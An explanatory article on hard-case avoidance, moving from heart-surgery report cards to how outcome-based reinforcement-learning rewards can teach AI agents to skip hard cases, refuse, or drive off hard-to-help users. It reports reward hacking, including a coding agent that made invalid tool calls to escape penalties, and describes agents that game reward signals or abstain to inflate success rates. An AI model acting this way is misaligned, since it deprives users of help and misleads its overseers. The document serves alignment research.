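# Hard-case avoidance by AI agents that choose their own tasks, users or refusals

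## What hard-case avoidance is and when an AI could do it

Hard-case avoidance means improving a measured result by not taking hard cases when taking them would have served people better. Researchers have studied it mostly in professionals whose pay or reputation depends on results, and heart surgeons are among the best-documented examples. AI developers create a similar incentive when they reward a system for what happens after it acts. Many AI systems now work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with some freedom about what to do next. An agent that can influence which tasks or users it gets can raise its score either by doing the work better or by ending up with easier work.

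### Report cards for heart surgery

In December 1990, New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked heart artery. It added rates for each surgeon in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both in November of that year. Both states used case-mix adjustment, which compares a result with what would be expected for a case of that difficulty.

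Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, asked whether surgeons and hospitals responded by turning away sicker patients. They saw several reasons to expect this even with adjustment. Surgeons know more about their patients than any database records, so they can pick patients who are healthier than they look in the data. A weak surgeon who operates only on healthy people is hard to tell from a good one, because both do well with such patients. And a few unlucky deaths can damage a surgeon's reputation much more than a few lucky survivals improve it.

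This is hard to test because once surgeons choose their patients, the people they operate on are no longer a fair sample. Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed people who might have needed the operation. They used records from Medicare, the US public insurance program for the elderly, on about 1.77 million heart attack patients between 1987 and 1994 and about 970,000 bypass patients. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little say over who arrives with one. The researchers compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania after the report cards with the change in other states over the same years. They measured how ill patients were beforehand mainly by hospital spending on them in the previous year.

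The average illness of bypass patients in the two states fell by about 4 to 5% relative to other states, but there was no such fall among heart attack patients. A heart attack patient's chance of getting a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, but the whole increase went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties (a less invasive procedure that reopens the artery) and fared worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by roughly 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks by around half a point from a base of 5.5%. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Mortality among sicker patients rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in another.

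When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had the operation, as earlier studies had done, mortality within a year appeared to fall by about one point. So the kind of figure the states published improved while sicker heart patients as a group did worse. The researchers concluded that the report cards had done net harm, at least in the short run. They also found a benefit, which was that teaching hospitals took on more of the severely ill. They cautioned that their data covered at most the first four years.

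Other researchers reached different conclusions. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998), in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*, found no sign that elderly New Yorkers had lost access to surgery. Between 1987 and 1992, the share who went out of state for a bypass fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and deaths within 30 days of surgery dropped by 33%, compared with 19% nationwide, even though patients were arriving at higher risk. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, compared hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state flagged a hospital for high mortality, the hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, out of a typical 50, but these were the healthier ones. Its number of high-risk patients did not change, and its adjusted mortality fell by 1.2 points. Some of that fall may be chance, since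 hospitals with unusually bad results tend to improve anyway. Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality*, studied a period in the early 1990s when Pennsylvania's surgeons knew report cards were coming but patients could not yet see them. If surgery had improved or surgeons had become choosier, the death rate among bypass patients should have fallen. It fell by only 0.05 points, and they inferred that neither had happened.

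Surveys of doctors, however, suggest avoidance. In *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (Schneider and Epstein, 1996), 63% of the cardiac surgeons surveyed were less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists had more trouble finding a surgeon for such patients. A review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), calls risk aversion the most consistently documented side effect of publishing results.

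These findings conflict less than they seem to. Peterson and colleagues' data stop in 1992, just as New York started naming surgeons. Cutler and colleagues compare hospitals within one state, so their comparison would miss a statewide retreat from very sick patients. Chen and Meinecke's result is the hardest to reconcile with the 2003 study, but it covers only Pennsylvania, and mostly years before Dranove and colleagues count the report cards there as in force. Some surgeons probably turned away some very sick patients. It is much less clear whether the report cards did more harm than good.

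### Low odds, low benefit and justified abstention

A hard case is a task, request or user for which success is unlikely, regardless of how much the agent's help would improve the chances. For example, a very ill hypothetical patient has a 60% chance of surviving the year with surgery and 20% without it, while a fairly healthy one has a 99% chance with surgery and 98% without. Surgery improves the very ill patient's chances by 40 percentage points and the healthy patient's by only one, but the surgeon's survival rate will look better if they operate on the healthy patient.

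Declining a risky operation can also be good medicine, if the operation would barely help the patient. Leivaditis and colleagues discuss "surgical courage", the willingness to operate on high-risk patients who stand to gain a lot, which excludes hopeless operations. Dranove and colleagues likewise allowed that a shift toward healthier patients could have done good if surgeons had previously been too quick to operate on the very sick. They inferred that the shift did harm from the patients' later outcomes.

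The same distinction applies to an AI system. Suppose an automated help desk gets 100 requests, 80 easy and 20 hard, and solves 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones when it tries. If it attempts everything, it solves 84. If it declines the hard ones, it solves 76 of the remaining 80. Its success rate on attempted cases (successes divided by cases attempted) rises from 84% to 95%, while its coverage (the share of offered cases that it attempts) drops to 80%. Whether this is avoidance depends on what happens to the 20 people it declined. If a human colleague solves 15 of their problems, declining served them better than trying, which would have solved only eight. If they have nowhere else to go, the success rate has improved at the expense of the eight people whose problems the system would have solved.

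Refusing is not in itself a fault. Abstention means giving no answer or taking no action, for example by saying "I don't know". Handoff means passing a case to a person or another system, or returning it to the user with a question. An assistant might reply "I don't know" when someone asks whether two medicines are safe together. This protects the user if the assistant could only have guessed and the user can call a pharmacist. But if the assistant could have worked out the answer, and the user has nobody else to ask and takes the pills anyway, the reply only keeps the assistant's error rate down.

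A single refusal rarely shows which kind it is. A more informative test keeps the difficulty of the case fixed and changes only whether the result counts. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a survey that comes close. In it, 66% of New York cardiac surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient, whose result the state would publish, than on an equally high-risk patient with a torn aorta, whose result it would not publish. The comparison isn't perfect, since a torn aorta leaves less time and fewer alternatives, but publication is the likely explanation for the difference.

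### Four choices open to an AI system

AI systems can have this kind of influence over their own cases at four points:

- Which task to take. A coding agent with a list of open bugs can correct a misspelled label and leave the occasional crash that nobody understands.
- Which users to keep. A language app can set a struggling learner such discouraging lessons that the learner quits, after which the average score of the remaining users goes up.
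- When to refuse or hand off. An airline's chat assistant can tell a customer with a tangled refund claim that it is unable to help, or send the claim to a human agent.
- Which surroundings to train in. A cleaning robot that picks its own practice rooms can stick to tidy ones and never get good at clutter.

None of these requires an intention to avoid hard cases, and nobody at the language company has to want weak learners gone. Training only has to strengthen whatever behavior tends to come before a high average score. Something similar has already happened outside the laboratory, where a commercial coding agent avoided risky edits.

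### How training on results works

The textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that acts, observes the resulting state of its environment and receives a reward, with the goal of accumulating as much reward as possible. An outcome reward is a training signal or payment computed from what happened after the agent did the work, not from how it did the work. For example, it might depend on whether a program passed its tests or whether a customer's problem came back.

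Many developers turn rewards into changed behavior with a policy gradient. The "policy" is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible actions. The model tries something, the reward comes in, and the training method adjusts the model's internal numbers so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. For one attempt, the adjustment is proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(a | x)

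Here x is the request, a is the model's response, and π(a | x) is the probability the model assigned to that response. The ∇ term is the direction of change that would make the response more likely. R is the reward, and b is a baseline, often the average reward. Training makes the response more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

Suppose the model can either answer a question or decline, and that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining 0. On questions that the model gets right one time in five, answering earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Declining earns more, so training makes declining more common on questions like these. The formula includes what the user needed only to the extent that somebody built it into R.

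Trainers often use a variant called group-normalised reward with language models. The best-known version is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are). If two attempts out of eight succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

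Comparing attempts at a single prompt offers some protection against hard-case avoidance, because a model isn't penalized for getting a difficult question. The protection fails if one of the attempts is a refusal. Under the earlier rewards of 1, −1 and 0, in a group of seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal scores about +2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. The comparison also doesn't cover choices made before the prompt, such as which task to pick up.

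### Delayed outcomes as a reward

In the examples so far, the reward can arrive within minutes. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue for agents that learn from consequences over months or years. They object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert rates advice before anyone knows whether it worked. A system that learns from such ratings can't discover good strategies that the raters undervalue.

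They propose "grounded" rewards instead, meaning signals from the environment. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity levels, while a language tutor's could be the user's exam results. Part of the appeal is waiting for long-term results, since a step that does nothing now, or even sets the user back, may still help later. In one version, the user states a goal such as learning Spanish, a neural network selects and combines the signals that fit it, and the selection is corrected over time using the user's reported satisfaction.

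One good reason to train on outcomes such as a user's actual fitness is that this can favor useful but unwelcome advice, which a rater might have marked down. But an exam result depends on the student as well as the help, just as a surgical death rate depends on the patients as well as the surgeon. In Silver and Sutton's examples, an assistant pursues the goal of its current user, so it can't switch to an easier one. The problem arises if a company trains one model on pooled results from many users, because the average result then depends on which users are included. Long delays make this worse. A learner who gives up in March doesn't sit the exam in June, which leaves a missing outcome, meaning a case with no recorded result and therefore no reward or penalty.

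The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to the plan on broader grounds. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that a capable enough agent could game any of the proposed signals. It could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker, bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam, or pressure the user into reporting satisfaction. He adds that letting user feedback choose among the signals doesn't help if they all lead to bad outcomes. Byrnes is mainly worried about future systems much more capable than today's, and accepts that for now developers can train an agent, see what goes wrong, change the reward and try again. Silver and Sutton also rely on correction, with the reward function changing when people show signs of concern, though they concede that this can't guarantee perfect alignment.

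An AI needs far less ingenuity to lose hard-to-help users than to bribe an examiner, so much weaker systems could do it. This is also hard to correct through feedback, because the users with the most to complain about may already have left.

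## Formal analysis: which reward rules pay for avoiding hard cases

Whether an agent gains by avoiding hard cases depends on how its reward treats failures, declined cases and results that never arrive. In a small example, an agent gets ten cases, six easy and four hard. When it attempts a case, its probability of success is 0.9 if the case is easy and 0.3 if it is hard.

### Ten cases under different rules

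If the agent attempts all ten cases, it can expect 6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3 = 6.6 successes, a rate of 66%. If it attempts only the six easy ones, it can expect 5.4 successes, a rate of 90%.

A reward that counts successes favors attempting everything, because each hard case adds 0.3 on average and declining adds nothing. A reward equal to the success rate on attempted cases favors declining the hard ones. It also gives the agent no incentive to attempt every easy case, since attempting one and declining the other nine cases still gives an expected success rate of 90%. If the agent instead gets 1 for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for declining, an easy case is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average and a hard one 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the agent again does better by declining the hard ones.

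Counting successes no longer keeps the agent from avoiding hard cases once it is short of time. If it can take only six of the ten cases, it can expect 5.4 successes from the six easy ones, compared with 3.0 from the four hard ones and two easy ones. The agent therefore has a reason to skip the hard cases even though failure carries no penalty.

None of these rules accounts for what would have happened without the agent. Suppose 85% of the easy cases would have turned out well anyway, but only 10% of the hard ones. The agent then adds 0.05 successes per easy case and 0.20 per hard case.

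| Expected score | All ten cases | Six easy cases | Four hard and two easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of successes | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Success rate on attempted cases | 66% | 90% | 50% |
| +1 success, −1 failure, 0 declined | 3.2 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Successes added by the agent | 1.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

An agent that declines the hard cases loses 0.80 of the 1.10 successes it could have added, or 73% of the benefit. If it has time for only six cases, starting with the hard ones does three times as much good as taking the easy ones, even though its success rate is 50%.

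These figures assume that nobody else helps the people whose cases the agent declines. As with the help desk, declining would be right if a more capable colleague took over. The agent's own results are the same whether or not someone does, so a reward computed only from those results is the same for justified abstention and avoidance.

### The threshold for attempting a case

The +1/−1/0 rule is one of a family. Let a success earn 1, a failure cost L and declining earn 0. An attempt with success chance p is then worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero when

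p > L / (1 + L)

This is Chow's rule. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derives when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 4 gives 0.8 and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. In the ten-case example, the agent gains by attempting the hard cases only if the penalty is below 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

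The rule gives good decisions if the penalty matches the real harm of an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* has the system abstain when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the loss from rejecting. If a botched repair does a customer nine times as much harm as a successful one does good, an agent should leave alone anything it has less than a 90% chance of fixing. But in the ten-case example, the only harm from a failed attempt is that the person goes without a success, so an attempt helps whenever p is above the chance of success without the agent. The threshold should therefore be 0.1 for hard cases and 0.85 for easy ones, which no single penalty can produce because the first requires a penalty of about 0.11 and the second about 5.7.

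Developers can also reward declining. If declining earns d, the agent should attempt a case when its chance of success p is greater than (L + d)/(1 + L). With no penalty for failure and 0.4 for declining, attempting only the easy cases earns 5.4 + 1.6 = 7.0, more than the 6.6 from attempting every case. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) treat d as the value of a fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model. Their method lets a model stop partway through an answer once its estimated chance of finishing correctly drops below d.

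Davidov and colleagues tested the method on OlympiadBench, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The small model Phi-3 solved 16% of them when it attempted all. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, its accuracy on the rest rose to 64%, against 34% for simpler ways of deciding when to abstain. It therefore answered only about six of every 100 problems correctly, down from 16. Abstaining this often is a poor trade unless something better takes over the other 90 problems, as they intend.

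Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has used a reward of this kind to train the model that suggests a programmer's next edit (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*). In a simplified version of the reward, the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets 0 for showing nothing. The penalty is a third of the reward, so the model gains on average from showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests held steady, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). So the model seems to have withheld mostly suggestions that users would have rejected, which is useful abstention.

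### Missing outcomes

An agent can have the same incentive without any stated penalty if some results go unrecorded. Suppose the agent attempts all ten cases and earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, but people whose hard cases fail give up without reporting it. Of the 3.4 expected failures, 2.8 are in hard cases. The recorded results are then 6.6 successes and 0.6 failures, a success rate of 92%, which is higher than the agent could get by openly declining the hard cases.

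Under policy-gradient training, this gap in the records can change the agent's behavior. Suppose the trainer compares each recorded result with a baseline of 0.66 and skips any case with no result. A success then scores +0.34, a failure −0.66 and a missing result 0. An honest attempt at a hard case with a 0.3 chance of success scores 0.3 − 0.66 = −0.36 on average, so training favors any action that loses the result. Losing the result becomes a hidden way to decline, and it scores better than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below the 0.66 baseline.

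This happened to Composer, a coding agent that Cursor trains on real users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

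Discarding a run is sometimes justified. *iCoder-27B* (2026), a report on a coding model for industrial use, describes runs in which the testing software broke down before evaluating the model's work. Counting these runs as failures would have taught the model to avoid actions that had nothing to do with the breakdown, so the developers discarded them and averaged over the valid runs. This is safe as long as the model can't cause the breakdown. Discarding examples with invalid tool calls went wrong for Composer because the model could cause those calls.

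Answers that run past a length limit are a less clear case, because the checker never sees a final answer and counting them as failures may punish good reasoning. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a controlled comparison of ways to handle them, using a 7-billion-parameter model that made 16 attempts at each mathematics problem with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments). When the developers counted unfinished answers as failures, overall accuracy rose during training. When they left these answers out, accuracy on finished answers rose, but overall accuracy fell and the share of unfinished answers climbed steadily. The developers thought this looked like reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its score without doing the task better.

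Their analysis expresses overall accuracy as the share of answers finished times the accuracy of those answers. This is coverage times the success rate on attempted cases, and leaving out unfinished answers rewards only the second factor. When the developers later tested the models with a 32,000-token limit, all treatments reached the same accuracy, so the better figures on finished answers hadn't reflected greater ability. Running out of tokens is different from declining a case, but it has the same effect on the score.

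The developers also tried a compromise, in which an unfinished answer counts as a zero in the group's average but the model isn't trained on it. Suppose two of eight attempts are right, two are wrong and four are unfinished. If the trainer ignores the unfinished ones, the right answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1. Finished answers then average zero, so there is no reward for finishing, and an unfinished answer does better than a wrong one. Under the compromise, the right answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6, so finished answers average about +0.6 and training favors finishing. In Skywork's comparison, overall accuracy kept rising under the compromise. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a paper on training research agents, uses the same method for runs that hit a length or turn limit.

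*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports similar results for coding models. The more unfinished answers the trainers exempted, the faster answers grew toward the maximum length. When they exempted all unfinished answers, performance rose quickly and then declined. They got better results with an exemption that excluded wrong or repetitive answers.

Missing outcomes don't always make hard cases look worse. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) gives the example of patients who skip self-assessments as their symptoms worsen, though some who feel well skip them too. If most of the silent patients are getting worse, treatment looks more successful than it is. An agent then has no reason to turn away very ill patients, but it also has little reason to help those who have stopped reporting.

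### Delayed outcomes

A late result can have the same effect as a missing one. Researchers have studied this in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) addresses data in which a zero can mean either a failure or a success that hasn't arrived yet. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) includes a version of the problem in which results that arrive after a fixed window are never recorded. If hard cases take three months to succeed and a trainer counts only the first month, a success chance of 0.3 will look like zero.

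The bias is worse when failures show up sooner than successes. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) shows that the best option can then look worse than an inferior one if a large enough share of results is outstanding. Hard cases often follow this pattern. A customer who gets a useless answer complains the same day, while one whose complicated problem is slowly improving has nothing to report yet.

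A long enough delay can make the reward favor easy cases over hard ones, even when it measures the right thing and every result eventually arrives. Many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of waiting. With a factor of 0.99 per day, a success after 180 days counts for about 0.16 of an immediate one. The 0.20 successes that the agent adds per hard case would then count for about 0.03, less than the 0.05 it adds by helping immediately with an easy case.

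Training may also fail to connect a late reward with the choice that led to it. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a test in which an agent's first action picks one of two branches. On one branch, a coin flip decides almost immediately whether the agent gets a reward. On the other, the reward depends on the agent choosing correctly at the last of 100 steps. Even after discounting, the slow branch is worth twice as much to an agent that acts well. Agents trained with methods that couldn't carry credit back across the delay learned to choose the coin flip. An agent choosing between a quick fix and a long repair faces the same problem, though neither branch in the test is a hard case.

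### When the developer picks the prompts

In much of today's training, the developer picks the prompts and the model only answers them. It may seem that hard-case avoidance can't arise there at all. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, provide the mathematics for this objection. They consider the usual procedure for reasoning models, in which the questions come from a fixed collection and each answer is simply right or wrong. They show that several common methods all maximize

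the average over questions of h(p)

where p is the chance of a correct answer to a given question and h is a function that always increases with p. For basic policy gradients, h is p itself. For rejection sampling, which trains only on correct answers, it is close to the logarithm of p, and for GRPO it is close to the arcsine of √p. Under any of them, the model can score higher only by becoming more likely to answer the questions it gets. The best possible model answers every question correctly, including the hard ones. Saying "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so it gains nothing.

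Group-normalised reward strengthens the objection. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that when k of G attempts succeed, the size of GRPO's adjustment is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. This is zero if all attempts have the same result and largest if they split evenly. In groups of eight, an easy case from the example (success chance 0.9) would produce eight identical results about 43% of the time, while a hard one (0.3) would do so only about 6% of the time. So the model would learn from the hard cases more often than from the easy ones. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, GRPO also improved results on the hardest prompts, while a version that didn't divide by the standard deviation stalled on them.

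Training can still neglect the hardest cases. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. Developers often reduce the role of such prompts further. Skywork's developers removed problems that their starting model never solved, along with those it always solved. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) draw prompts with a weight of √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is the model's estimated success rate. A hard case from the example then comes up about 1.5 times as often as an easy one, but a prompt that the model never solves comes up only a tenth as often as the hard case. Developers can also lose hard cases by accident. A cap on prompt length in the iCoder-27B project removed most of the tasks from one chip-design test, so the reported score covered only the shortest ones until the developers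 raised the cap. In all these cases, the developers' selection affects what the model gets good at, but the model hasn't learned to avoid anything.

The objection is therefore right about training in which each prompt contains one case that the model has to answer, but it fails when the model chooses the case after seeing the prompt. Suppose the prompt lists ten bugs and tells the model to fix one. All eight attempts start from this prompt, but four choose an easy bug and four choose a hard one. The average reward is about 0.6, and on average the attempts at easy bugs score 0.3 above it and the attempts at hard bugs 0.3 below. Group normalisation doesn't cancel this difference, because it only cancels differences between prompts. Davis and Recht's result still holds, since training still raises the chance of success given the prompt, but the model can now raise that chance by choosing an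 easier bug.

A reward rule can also favour declining within an episode, if declining earns more than failing. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, study rewards of 1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They show that group normalisation can change the threshold, which is the probability of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Once a model abstains on nearly everything, a group of eight usually contains at most one answer. Dividing by the standard deviation then removes the size of the penalty, so that answer scores about +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, whatever the value of L. This makes the effective penalty 1 and the effective threshold 0.5.

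Che and colleagues are mainly concerned with large penalties. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but training pushes it to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The same formula causes the opposite problem when the penalty is small. A developer who wants the model to keep trying hard cases might set the penalty L at 0.25, which lowers the threshold to 20%. The model should then attempt the hard cases in the example, where its chance of being right is 30%. But if it has already become very reluctant to answer, training will push it to decline them anyway. Che and colleagues show that, under some conditions, such training leads a model to abstain on everything.

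Group comparisons also require several attempts at the same prompt, which is rarely possible with live users. A company can't repeat the same month-long tutoring relationship with one learner eight times. Xu and Ding's method needs only one attempt at a time, because it compares the result with a running record of how the model has done on that prompt. A one-off request from a customer has no such record, so the trainer has to use other cases to estimate the expected result. No comparison within a prompt accounts for users who leave for good after one session.

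### Baselines and adjusted rewards

A baseline might seem to solve the problem, because it measures each result against what was expected. It doesn't, as long as it is the same whichever case the agent chooses. Suppose the agent chooses an easy case with probability s and a hard one otherwise, and training changes s through a single adjustable number (its log-odds). With a baseline b, the average push toward easy cases is

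s(1 − s) × [(0.9 − b) − (0.3 − b)] = 0.6 × s(1 − s)

The baseline cancels out. Whether b is 0, 0.66 or anything else, training pushes equally hard toward the easy cases.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this holds in general. The baseline adds b × ∇ log π(a | x) to the update for each action the model might take. Averaging over these actions weights each term by its probability π(a | x), which gives b times the change in the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the change is zero. The baseline therefore makes individual updates less noisy without changing the agent's goal.

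The proof requires b to be the same for every action. If b varies by action, it can't come outside the sum, and, as *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) points out, the extra term may no longer vanish. Missing outcomes are a problem for the same reason. The trainer in the earlier example subtracted 0.66 from recorded results but not from missing ones, which amounted to a penalty of 0.66 for letting a result be seen.

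*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays soccer badly but whose team wins because of a strong teammate, Megan. Ordinary training would reinforce everything Alice did. Including Megan's skill in the baseline is a legitimate correction, because Alice had no influence over that skill. If Alice had picked Megan for the team, however, the correction would also remove the credit for picking her. This would bias an estimate of the original goal, but it is the desired effect if the aim is for Alice to learn to play well rather than to pick strong teammates.

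The same goes for an agent that picks its cases. A developer can subtract the expected result for the chosen case from the reward, so that the adjusted amount also rewards the choice of case. If the expected results are the agent's success rates at the start of training, 0.9 on easy cases and 0.3 on hard ones, the average reward for every case is initially zero. The agent gains nothing by switching to easier cases and can raise its reward only by getting better at the work. But it also has no reason to prefer hard cases, or to attempt a case instead of declining it for a reward of zero.

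Subtracting the chance of success without the agent goes further, because it makes hard cases worth more than easy ones. An easy case is then worth 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and a hard one 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The agent does best by attempting every case, starting with the hard ones if its time is limited. In the formula above, the push toward easy cases changes from 0.6 × s(1 − s) to −0.15 × s(1 − s), so training moves the agent toward hard ones.

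Case-mix adjustment is difficult in practice because both adjustments depend on good estimates of each case's chance of success. Suppose that two of the four hard cases have a success chance of 0.5 and the other two 0.1, but the developer subtracts 0.3 from the reward for each. An agent that can tell them apart gains 0.2 on average from each of the first two and loses 0.2 on average on each of the other two, so it again does best by declining the hardest cases. New York's heart surgeons had the same opportunity, because they knew things about their patients that were not in the state's records.

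## Models and simulations of systems that lose their hard-to-help users

A service can end up with users who are easier to help without turning anyone away. Suppose a language app teaches fast learners slightly better than slow ones. Slow learners quit more often, so the average result of those who remain goes up. The developers then train the next version mostly on data from fast learners, so it suits slow learners even less. Researchers have studied this loop with equations and simulated users, and have also asked when training might reward a system for driving people away.

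### Retraining on the users who stay

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modeled the loop in rounds. In each round, group k has λ_k users, and the current model θ gives them an average loss (a measure of error) of R_k(θ). The group's size in the next round is

λ_k × ν(R_k(θ)) + b_k

where b_k is the number of newcomers and ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as their loss rises. The developer then chooses the θ with the lowest average loss over everyone who is now using the service, and the cycle repeats. Each group counts in proportion to its size, and the retraining ignores who might leave next.

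In one of their examples, two groups have ideal settings of −1 and 1, a user's loss is the squared distance from the ideal, and the share who stay is e^(−loss). The setting could be the pace of lessons in the language app, with slow learners at −1, fast learners at 1 and 1,000 newcomers of each kind per round. A pace of 0 gives everyone a loss of 1. About 37% then stay each round, and both groups settle at about 1,580 learners. But this balance is unstable, because a small lead for either group grows by about 10% per round. If the app starts with 2,000 fast and 1,400 slow learners, the equations give the following results:

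| | Start | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learners | 2,000 | 2,890 | 6,010 |
| Slow learners | 1,400 | 1,170 | 1,060 |
| Loss of fast learners | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Loss of slow learners | 1.38 | 2.03 | 2.89 |
| Average loss, current users | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Average loss, newcomers | 1.03 | 1.18 | 1.49 |

The app's average loss almost halves and its total number of users doubles, so neither figure would worry the company. But half the newcomers are slow learners, and the share of slow learners who stay each round drops from 25% to 6%. The loss averaged over newcomers rises by more than 40%. Unlike the agent in the ten-case example, the app declines nobody. Slow learners were no harder to teach at first, but became hard to help because the app adapted to other users.

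Hashimoto and colleagues propose fixing this with distributionally robust optimization, which trains for the worst mix of users within some distance of the current one. The developer sets a threshold η and minimizes the average of max(loss − η, 0)². Well-served users, whose losses fall below η, add nothing to this average, while users with large losses count for much more. In the language app, this would move the pace back toward the middle. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only roughly how small the smallest group might be.

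In a simulated classification task, accuracy for the minority group collapsed after about 300 rounds of ordinary retraining in most runs, but stayed at around 80% with the robust method. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems on 1,000 crowdworkers, who retyped tweets written in either African-American or Standard American English and said whether they would keep using the system. For the African-American English tweets, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while the other group did slightly worse. A live experiment would have been too expensive, so the researchers used these answers to simulate how user numbers would change.

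The method can give faulty or malicious data the same extra weight as a struggling minority, because the two can look alike. It may also waste effort on cases where the loss would be high no matter how well the system handled them. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans.

### When training rewards changing the users

This model gives the app no credit for losing slow learners. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined when a training method would give a system credit for this kind of change. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in its own future inputs, including who its users are. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning leads to fewer collisions. But a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score either by getting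 better at prediction or by ending up with more predictable readers, and its developers want only the first.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior "present" if the behavior would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner wouldn't learn the behavior even with unlimited training. Changing the training method can "reveal" a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same. They built two very simple "unit tests" to detect this.

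In one test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with a mean of zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best guess for both is zero, but guessing above 0.5 for the second number removes all the randomness from the first number on the next step. This raises the learner's expected loss by about 0.25 now and makes its next task easier. A learner fails the test to the extent that it guesses this way.

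The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Reward now | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more reward immediately but reduces the next step's reward by 1. The agent's training counts only the immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperating is a failure here because it means the agent has learned to give up immediate reward to improve its own future circumstances.

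Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests, but they often failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, a form of meta-learning (using one learning process to tune another). This method trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made failure more common.

This happens because the two levels of training compare rewards over different periods. Within a step, cooperating always earns less than defecting, so the inner training discourages it. But a learner that happens to cooperate repeatedly earns 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The outer loop compares their results and copies the cooperator, whether or not any learner planned ahead.

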